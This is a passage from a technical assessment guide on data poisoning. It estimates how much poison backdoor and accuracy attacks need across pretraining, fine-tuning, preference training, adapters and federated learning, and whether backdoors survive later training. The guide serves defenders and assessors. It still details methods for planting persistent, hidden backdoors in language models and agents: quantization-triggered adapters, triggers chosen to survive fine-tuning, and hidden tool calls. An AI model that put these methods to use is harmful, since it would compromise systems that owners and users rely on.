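The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there was enough of it, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it does in many real training runs. An assessor can ask the owner for the order of the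 training data and the learning rate, including how it changes during training.

### What the 250 figure leaves open

Gibberish and language switching are convenient to study because a model can show them straight after pretraining, but they are simple behaviours that few attackers would want. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, or whether these backdoors would survive realistic safety training in a large model. The result also doesn't establish whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters.

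### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Later experiments suggest that complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports on backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more, over ten times the GPT-3.5 figure. It depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181.

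The amount of poison also had an upper limit in these runs. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to catch. An attack on a small fine-tuning set can therefore fail because it uses too much poison.

In pretraining, Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues and got a weaker result. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens used in the gibberish attack. Right after pretraining, their script-running backdoor, triggered here by a rare string, activated at least once in 32 tries on only 0.2% of test prompts. After the later stages of training, the figure was between 20% and 24%, probably because the model had by then learned to run commands. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed almost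 all of the effect. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a single run.

Some triggers also need more poisoned data than others. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, several image triggers worked poorly when they appeared in 1% of the fine-tuning data, but all of them worked well at about 5%.

### General damage needs a share

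Indiscriminate poisoning is different because the attacker has to outweigh the clean data. Suppose an attacker wants a spam filter to be wrong on 10% of all mail and can flip labels in its training set. A filter that fits as many training examples as possible will follow the majority of the labels within that 10%, so the attacker must flip slightly more than half of them, or just over 5% of the whole set. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves more generally that corrupting slightly more than half of a given share of the sample can be enough to force that share of errors. If the dataset doubles, the attacker has to flip twice as many labels.

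Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out a minimum for attackers who add examples and leave the existing ones alone. Training settles when the pulls of all the examples on the model cancel out. To make it settle on a bad model, the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data towards a better one. In logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes, this requires:

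poisoned examples ÷ clean examples ≥ P ÷ 0.28

P is the average pull of a clean example away from the bad model, and 0.28 is the most that one poisoned example can pull the other way. If P is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones, however cleverly the attacker writes them.

In least-squares regression, a common method for predicting a number such as a price, any share of poisoned data can be enough, because one extreme data point can shift the model's predictions as far as the attacker likes. An assessor of a forecasting model shouldn't rely on thresholds measured on classifiers.

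Lu and colleagues then attacked real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, adding three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones cut accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, from about 95%. Two earlier attacks had cut it by about 6 points. Lu and colleagues were aiming for a model 21.7 points less accurate than the clean one. By their formula, reaching it would take 1.29 poisoned images per clean image, and few outsiders could supply more data than the owner has.

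Simple models were easier to damage. A logistic-regression model for handwritten digits lost about 23 points at 3% poison and 64 at 10%. Much of the loss came from pixel values that no real image contains. When the researchers kept the poison within the normal range, the losses fell to 11 and 27 points. An owner who rejects impossible values can more than halve the damage with almost no effort.

This calculation probably doesn't apply to a backdoor, because the clean data contains no examples with the trigger. None of it counteracts the poisoned examples, however much the owner adds.

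### Some targets are much harder than others

The amount of poison a targeted attack needs depends heavily on the input it targets. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, an earlier version of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran 72,000 attacks on CIFAR-10 images, with poison making up 1% of the training data. They wanted to predict, without running an attack, which images would be hard to attack. Their main measure is how often 100 models trained only on clean data classified a given image correctly over the whole course of training.

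The measure separated easy targets from hard ones well. The clean models classified one picture of a car correctly 99.9% of the time, and 22% of attacks on it succeeded. The success rate was 90% for another picture that they got right 68% of the time, and 99% for one that they nearly always got wrong. Looking only at the finished model would have missed these differences. In one comparison, clean models ended up more than 99% confident about two groups of images, yet attacks succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

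At 1% poison, some classes were so easy to attack that hard and easy targets looked alike. Xu and colleagues noticed this with pictures of dogs and repeated the attack with less poison:

| Poison as share of training data | Success on hard targets | Success on easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

An outsider with a small budget would so do far better against an easy target. Success also depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. For pictures of aeroplanes, the average success rate ranged from 57% for the hardest wrong label to 74% for the easiest.

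The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the model's design and the training method, so a real outsider would probably need more poison. An owner can still use the method. If a few inputs matter most, such as one person's face in a recognition system, the owner can check how reliably clean models handle them and assume that attacking the inputs they handle unreliably takes less poison. The method has so far produced estimates only for classifiers.

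### The choice of examples

Most experiments pick the examples to poison at random. An attacker who picks them carefully can achieve a much higher success rate with the same number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They changed only which examples carried the trigger, keeping the trigger, the goal, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

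One experiment used nine poisoned examples and 900 clean ones to make the model refuse ordinary requests. Random selections gave 20% success on average, and the best selection gave 80%. The examples also affect one another. In a smaller version of the test, a carefully built set of two examples had no effect, three gave 33% success and four gave 76%. When an attack uses so few examples, adding one more can make it succeed where it had failed.

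The researchers trained and tested a model about 1,500 times to learn which sets work, so an attacker needs a substitute model and a fair amount of computing power to select sets this way. The results carried over only partly to nine other models, where the selected sets beat the best of ten random ones in six cases for two of the backdoors and in four cases for the third.

Muhamed and colleagues' results also suggest that clean data can sometimes protect a model. When they doubled the clean data and processed all of it in every training step, their attacks stopped working. With ordinary small batches, some runs still reached 71%. Their fine-tuning sets were small and the model went through them up to 100 times, so nine examples might well be too few in a dataset of 100,000.

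In code models, choosing which examples to poison, rather than picking them at random, helps most when the attacker can poison very little of the data. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the training data for a model that detects security flaws (*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*). For one type of trigger, selected examples raised the attack's success rate by 14 points over an unpoisoned model, while random examples raised it by only 3.9. They also cite earlier work in which selected examples matched the success of random ones and needed only 47–75% as much poison.

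The headline success rate in that test was 70.7%, but the model had only two answers to choose from, and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer about 57% of the time. An assessor should subtract the unpoisoned model's rate from any published success rate before using it.

### Poison at more than one stage

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning, the preference training that followed it, or both, so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

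| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in preference training | Success after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time before preference training. Clean preference training disabled the backdoor but did not remove it completely, since a little poison in fine-tuning still made poison in preference training more effective.

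The percentages in the two columns have different bases. The fine-tuning percentages are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples in a set of 24,500. So 4% is 180 examples, or 0.7% of all the examples used at that stage, and 0.5% is about 23 examples. The preference-training percentages are shares of pairs of answers. Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and call the result a fixed budget of 1.5%, but poisoning the same percentage of each dataset can take an attacker very different amounts of work.

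They also tested a form of preference training in which a separate model, trained on the pairs, scores the answers. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

An assessor who clears each stage separately could therefore approve a system that is vulnerable as a whole. If the same outsider has access to both datasets, such as through one annotation contractor, the assessor should include both budgets in one calculation.

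### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the attack work. In the cases discussed above, clean data either diluted the poison or made no difference.

Researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a request from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in lists that the original model had written for other users, up to 100,000 of them. With all 100,000 included, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

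Longer training doesn't explain the result, because the same number of steps on the poison alone produced no German. Twenty times as much poison without clean data gave at most 4%. The effect also appeared outside this unusual set-up, in a small image classifier. Training it with 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch caused errors on 9.8% of other patched digits, and adding 9,000 clean digits raised that to 60.5%.

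Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (writing lists of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attach German to the task, which takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary conversation contains no lists of numbers, so no German appears. Clean lists without the name break the tie: the task now occurs without German, and the name is left as the explanation. In their formula, the strength of the backdoor is

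L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for the resistance to changing what the model does with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

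The experiments fit this pattern. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German output disappeared. The attack also still needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared once there were about 500 poisoned ones. At very low poisoning rates, more clean data weakened the attack again.

These results come from fine-tuning two small language models and from one tiny image classifier, all on data the researchers built for the purpose. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. But it undermines the natural check of training a model on a suspicious batch alone to see whether anything happens. The test has to include the clean data that will surround the batch in the real run.

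### Setting the requirement

The amount of poison an attacker needs should be estimated as a range, separately for each goal and each training stage that an outsider can reach. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, combines published attacks into longer scenarios without assuming that success rates transfer from one experiment to another. An assessor should be equally cautious and treat the figures below as starting points.

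| Goal and stage | Amounts measured so far | How to count |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor, pretraining | Failure at 100 long documents, success at 250 | Documents and tokens, until somebody separates them |
| Backdoor that runs commands, pretraining | 100 million tokens for 20–24% success in 32 tries | Tokens; the minimum is unknown |
| Backdoor, fine-tuning | 9 selected examples among 900 clean ones, 20–90 in ordinary tests, about 1,000 for hidden tool calls | Number of examples |
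| Backdoor, fine-tuning and preference training | About 23 examples plus 1% of preference pairs | Both stages together |
| One chosen input, image classifier | 0.1% for easy targets, up to 1% for hard ones | Share of the training data |
| General loss of accuracy, image classifier | 3% for a loss of about 14 points | Share, relative to the clean data |

Suppose the organisation with the spam filter fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 messages, and an outsider can get 60 mislabelled messages into that set. For a backdoor that lets marked mail through, 60 is within the range of 20 to 90 for simple behaviour, so the assessor should treat the requirement as met. For general damage, the outsider controls 0.6% of the messages, whereas experiments that used 3% produced a moderate loss, so that attack looks unlikely. Using a single threshold for both attacks would have misjudged one of them.

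The assessor also has to decide what counts as success. *SilentCall* set the threshold at 90%, while Hu and colleagues accepted one success in 32 tries. For an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day, a backdoor that works in 1% of cases may be serious, and it would take less poison than the published figures suggest.

If the budget falls inside the range, the owner can narrow the range by planting a harmless behaviour in a copy of the real training data. The test should use the owner's learning rate and all the clean data, try several amounts of poison and several selections of examples, and compare the result with an unpoisoned model after the last stage of training. A negative result applies only to the attacks the owner tried. It doesn't establish the minimum amount of poison an attack needs, since better-chosen examples can reduce that amount even if the system stays the same.

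## Models and model updates that come from outside

Comparing a poison budget with a poison requirement makes sense when the attacker can reach only the data. But many owners also get parts of the model from others, such as a base model they fine-tune, an adapter they attach to it, or updates from other participants in a shared training project. The suppliers of these parts train them on their own computers and data, and can use as much poison as they like. They don't need access to the owner's data, because the owner installs the poisoned part.

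### Downloaded base models

Everything a model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning starts from the supplier's weights and changes them to fit the owner's examples. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the trigger does not directly correct a backdoor, but it may still weaken it by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other behavior.

Attackers can design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that fine-tuning removed backdoors in a model's higher layers, but not those in its first layers. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot-control models by planting the backdoor only in parts of the model that normally change little during fine-tuning. The attacker had no access to the user's data or to the later training. After fine-tuning on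 clean data, the backdoor worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two sets of simulated tasks, and 79.8% of the time in real-world tasks. An earlier attack worked 32–39% of the time. The poisoned models also did their normal work about as well as clean ones.

Other backdoors survive fine-tuning less well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a language model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that started from a clean base, so its accuracy did not indicate a backdoor.

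A supplier can also use poisoning rates that an outsider could almost never reach. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the compromised base models were trained on data in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, including sets of up to about 5,000 examples for a tool-using agent.

Sometimes the owner's fine-tuning activates the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which the supplier simulates a customer's fine-tuning while building the model. The released model behaves normally until a customer fine-tunes it, and then the harmful behaviour emerges. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar attack on image models that uses only substitute data the attacker already holds. The owner therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the downloaded one.

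The supplier may even obtain the victim's data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base model with a hidden instruction that makes it reproduce the data a customer later fine-tunes it on. The copies became more accurate as the number of passes through that data rose from one to ten. To collect the copies, the attacker must be able to send requests to the fine-tuned model.

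Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned third-party models, so many companies are exposed to this route. Malicious uploads don't always involve poisoning, though. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four pieces of real malware in models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. One opened a connection that would give an outsider control of the victim's computer. A malware scanner may catch harmful code like this that is packed in with a model. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so a scanner that looks for harmful code can't detect it.

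### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a base model does and leaves the base's own weights alone. In a widely used kind, called LoRA, the output of a layer becomes:

output = W × input + B × A × input

An adapter leaves the base model's table of weights, W, unchanged and adds two much narrower tables, A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and A and B are each 16 numbers wide, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. That is still enough to carry a backdoor. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an owner who verifies the base model's files won't notice anything wrong, because those files haven't changed.

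Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) that a poisoned adapter can also pass a behavioural test and misbehave afterwards. Their attack relies on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. If a quantized model can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3, a rounding error of −0.037. Anyone with the public base model can calculate these errors in advance. Li and colleagues trained adapters that behave normally without the rounding errors but make a wrong decision of the attacker's choosing with them.

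One of the three adapters, built for content moderation, labelled requests in a restricted category, such as controlled substances, as safe. Another labelled negative financial news as neutral, and the third made an assistant call the wrong software function. Once the base model was quantized, the subject of an ordinary request was enough to trigger each behaviour, without a special word or symbol in the input.

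With 20% poison, the adapters made the wrong decision an average of 75% of the time for moderation, 99% for finance and 94% for function calls across five quantization methods. At full precision, the rates were 7.3%, 1.3% and 0%. A harmless moderation adapter also had a rate of 7.3% at full precision, so a test at that precision would have shown no difference between it and the poisoned one.

For two of the adapters, Li and colleagues also varied the amount of poison:

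| Poison in the attacker's training set | Moderation, after quantization | Function calls, after quantization | At full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.2% | 48.0% | At most 9% and 2.4% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 98.4% | About 18% for both |

These percentages are shares of the attacker's own training set. Nobody else can limit them, so even the 1% result doesn't mean the attack needs a small budget in the sense used for web data. Instead, the risk of discovery restrains the attacker. At full precision, the behaviour stayed largely dormant with up to 20% poisoned data but began to show at 50%.

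The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly how the victim will quantize the model. On nine settings left out of the training, success ranged from 25% to almost 100%, depending on the task and method. It was 40–78% with three other 4-bit quantization tools, but only 12–16% with an 8-bit method, which rounds more finely. Merging the adapter into the base before quantizing also weakened the attack, but average success was still 43–63%. Li and colleagues tested only three tasks, on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Even if they don't, an owner who will run the adapter on a quantized base has to test it on that base.

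### How one update can dominate an average

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each participant trains the model locally and sends back an update, which is the change in each weight. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

Suppose ten companies train a spam filter this way, and one of its weights is 2.0. Nine honest companies each send a change of +0.1. The tenth wants the weight to be 5.0.

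| What the tenth company sends | Average change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, like the others | +0.10 | 2.10 |
| +3, the change it wants | +0.39 | 2.39 |
| +30, ten times the change it wants | +3.09 | 5.09 |
| +30, which the server cuts to a limit of 0.5 | +0.14 | 2.14 |

Averaging divides the tenth company's update by ten, so the company multiplies it by ten first. If it does this for every weight, the shared model becomes roughly the model the company prepared. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues called this model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). Their models did the normal task well but also contained a backdoor, such as classifying cars with racing stripes as birds or completing a certain sentence with a chosen word.

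In their experiments, a single participant who scaled the update up 100-fold raised the backdoor's success to almost 100% in one round, without affecting accuracy on the normal task. Poisoning only that participant's data had no such effect. The backdoor faded as honest participants kept training, although even a fairly weak one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted late in training lasted longest, because by then the honest updates mostly cancelled one another out.

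In a word-prediction system with about 80,000 participants, an attacker using model replacement achieved an average success of 50% by controlling eight of them. The server picked 100 participants per round, so one of the eight would take part about once every hundred rounds. To do as well by poisoning data alone, an attacker would need at least 50 times as many participants. The paper gives two figures for this, 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another.

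### What a size limit changes

A server can shrink any update that exceeds a set size, as in the last row of the table. Real updates contain millions of numbers, so the limit applies to the overall length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With plain averaging, hostile participants can then move the model in one round by at most:

(hostile participants ÷ participants in the round) × size limit

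In the spam-filter example, that is 1/10 × 0.5 = 0.05. An attacker can no longer gain influence by multiplying an update, and needs more participants instead.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such a limit together with a little random noise, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 participants in the round, or 5%. An attacker with 1% of all participants would average only ten per round, so the defense is a big improvement over a system in which a single participant is enough. For five of the ten sentences they tried, the backdoor needed an update larger than one of the limits they used. But limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack altogether also made the model much worse at its normal task. The test covered a single round, and an attacker who takes part in many rounds may be able to add a backdoor gradually.

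An assessor should also ask whether the server can enforce the limit. To protect participants' privacy, some systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the combined update. The server can't measure individual updates unless the encryption scheme has a built-in size check. If participants' devices apply the limit, a hostile participant can skip it.

### How many participants an attacker can control

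In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have greatly overstated the danger to real systems. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were hostile. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only poisons the data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters their updates. They put the price of a suitable phone at about $25, so 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of a billion, would cost about $2.5 million, not including the cost of breaking into them or hiding the operation from security software.

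Their results only partly support their conclusion that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with plain averaging. With 0.1% of participants poisoning their data, accuracy fell by two points or less on three datasets. But with 0.01% sending altered updates, it fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters, from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on photographs. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant. The evidence that simple defences work is much stronger. With defences such as a size limit on updates, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were hostile.

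The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues also don't contradict those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy, and a backdoor doesn't need to do that. Eight participants out of 80,000 is 0.01%, the share they consider realistic. An owner who uses plain averaging with no size limit therefore can't cite their paper as evidence that backdoors are infeasible.

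The percentages are also hard to apply to smaller systems. In a system with 10,000 participants, 0.01% is one device, and almost any attacker can afford more than one phone. The assessor should estimate how many devices or accounts an attacker could obtain and divide by the number of participants, rather than start from a published percentage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the system keeps fake accounts out. If it doesn't, an attacker can add participants very cheaply. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes a test with 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones. In 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and defence, the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. *XFED* (2026) notes that an attacker can run many fake participants on emulators at relatively low cost, though verifying participants can limit this. It also says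 a successful attack typically requires around 20% of genuine participants, which would be out of reach in a very large system.

Recent papers still disagree about how serious a threat model replacement is. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat to defend against, whereas *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mostly agree with the second view, because many attacks need several hostile participants in every round, which an attacker can't arrange if the server chooses participants at random. If the server chooses ten of 100 participants per round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99%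 chance of getting at least four chosen.

Chen and colleagues then retested six backdoor attacks with 1–10% hostile participants, random selection, and participants whose data, devices and connections differed. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On two tabular datasets, most did poorly or were unstable, and one reached a high success rate only while ruining the model's normal accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't have attackers send oversized updates because they found that these can noticeably damage accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage, so an owner can't rely on lost accuracy to reveal an attack. Even 1% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow, so the retest is weak evidence about systems with millions of participants.

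Differences between honest participants can also help the attacker. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) finds that an attacker needs fewer hostile participants when honest updates point in many directions, because hostile updates that all point the same way then dominate more easily. An owner whose participants hold very different data should therefore allow for attacks that need fewer hostile participants than tests on uniform data suggest.

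Small groups, such as banks or hospitals training a model together, need to be judged separately. They rarely have more than a hundred participants, and all of them usually take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks through altered updates unlikely in these groups, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Those are reasons to trust the members, but they don't protect the averaged update if an attacker breaks into one of them. One compromised company out of ten supplies 10% of the updates in every round, and it can replace the shared model if the size of updates isn't limited.

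Most federated learning software has no default defence against poisoning. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms from industry and universities, and 11 of them offer no specific protection against it. An assessor should therefore check the owner's configuration for a size limit.

### What to record

For every component that comes from outside, the assessor should record where it came from, who can publish or change it, and whether the owner has fixed its version. The record has to name the account that published the exact copy in use, not only the original developer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, leaves its weights intact, changes the code around it, and re-uploads the bundle as if it were the official release.

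The assessment also has to cover every file in the download. Besides the weights, a download may include loading scripts, prompt templates and a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and any of these can change what the model does. A cryptographic hash of each file identifies the exact version, which a label such as "latest" doesn't do because it may later point to a different file. A hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the owner recorded it, so it doesn't detect poisoning that happened earlier.

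Federated updates have no fixed version, because new ones arrive in every round. The assessor should instead record how many participants one party could control, how the system verifies new participants, how many take part in each round, and what limit applies to the size of each update. Anyone who can change the training software on all the devices, such as the app's publisher, counts as controlling every participant.

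A record for the organisation with the spam filter might look like this:

| Component | Where it came from | Who can publish or change it | Version fixed? | Participants one party could control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer's official account | The developer's release team | Yes, by hash | Not applicable |
| Adapter | A stranger's account on a model-sharing site | The account holder | No, the server fetches the newest copy at each restart | Not applicable |
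| Federated updates | Ten partner companies | Each company's IT staff | No, new updates arrive every week | Three, because three partners share an IT contractor |

The adapter needs attention first here, because one stranger can change the filter at any time without the owner noticing. The contractor comes next. Each partner is supposed to control a tenth of the updates, but anyone who breaks into the contractor controls 30%. A size limit chosen with one hostile partner in mind would then let through three times the expected influence.

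## What must still hold after training

Once enough poison has entered training, it causes harm only if its effect survives any later training and the inference conditions hold while the model is in use. An attacker with access only to the training data has little control over either, but a hired trainer can avoid much of the difficulty by delivering a finished model.

### Pretraining poison in finished chatbots

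In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last until a chatbot is ready for use. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison that imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Each model then went through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data, which included safe answers to harmful requests.

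| What the attacker wanted | Trigger needed? | Result after the clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers when the trigger was present |
| Copies of the hidden prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| A preference for one product, or a false belief | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

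The gibberish attack also worked with a hundredth of the poison, about 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four attacks met this low standard, but that doesn't mean all three worked reliably.

The failure of the harmful-request attack is also only weak evidence that safety training removes backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text, so part of the backdoor had survived. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining, weren't capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. They contrast their result with that of Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors through fine-tuning and found that later safety training did not remove them.

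The lasting product bias seems to contradict Graf and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning removed most of a similar effect. The format of the poison may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used web comments rather than imitation chats, and poison that resembles a chat may last longer in a chatbot.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their script-running backdoor. In their largest model, with a file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of test prompts when the poison imitated chats, but on 92.7% when it consisted of documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. They suggest that clean training taught the agent how to use its tools without correcting what it had learned from those documents. An assessor therefore can't rely on a filter that looks for fake chats.

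In the largest model, the backdoor persisted through every stage of clean training. It succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised command-line tasks and received rewards for correct results. The final rates were lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. A prompt counted as a success in all these figures if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the pipeline left out a stage that many developers now use, training on extra high-quality text after the main pretraining.

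The content of the clean examples helps explain these results. Safe answers to harmful requests directly oppose a backdoor that produces harmful answers. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues built to switch a model into German nearly disappeared after training on English answers. But nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the attacker's rule about file paths. The pattern has exceptions, including Hubinger and colleagues' result, but an assessor will probably learn more from which behaviours the later training covered than from how long it lasted.

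### Fine-tuning can preserve a backdoor

An owner might fine-tune a downloaded model on clean data for the same task that the attacker targeted. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The models had to judge the sentiment of a sentence, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer when trigger words followed the sentence. The researchers fine-tuned the models on clean sentences, then on programming and mathematics with some of the clean sentences mixed in.

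| Model | Ordinary backdoor at release | Ordinary backdoor after clean sentences | Persistent backdoor after clean sentences | Persistent backdoor after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The persistent version of the attack uses trigger words chosen so that weight changes that help with the clean task also help the backdoor. As a result, the owner's fine-tuning maintains the backdoor. An attacker needs access to a model to choose such words. A supplier has that access, but someone who only posts data may not.

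Methods that preserve a model's old skills can also preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the new tasks without the old sentences, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the old task also fell, to 81%. With the old sentences mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Freezing part of the model kept accuracy at 95% and the backdoor's success rate at 100%.

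If an owner plants an ordinary backdoor in a test copy and fine-tuning removes it, that is little evidence that fine-tuning would also remove a backdoor planted by a supplier who expected the model to be fine-tuned. The experiment covers only small models and one simple behaviour, though, and larger models might respond differently.

### Why updating the whole network defeats some targeted attacks

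Some targeted attacks depend on part of the model staying unchanged. Suppose an owner downloads an image classifier, keeps the part that turns a picture into features (a list of numbers) and retrains only the last part, which turns features into a label. An attacker wants a particular dog photo to be labelled "parrot". The attacker slightly alters a parrot photo so that its features nearly match those of the dog photo, then gets the altered photo into the fine-tuning data.

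The altered photo still looks like a parrot, so its label looks correct. The last part of the model learns to label the features this photo shares with the dog photo as "parrot", and later gives the dog photo the same label. Cinà and colleagues explain that if the owner also retrains the part that produces the features, the two photos' features no longer match and the attack fails.

The assessor should ask which parts of the network the owner retrains. Retraining the whole network doesn't stop every targeted attack. Nelson and colleagues' attack on a rival's bid, for example, used the words in the training emails and didn't depend on fixed features.

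### What periodic retraining does

Regular retraining does not always remove old poison, though owners often imply that it does. The result depends on what each new version starts from and which data it uses.

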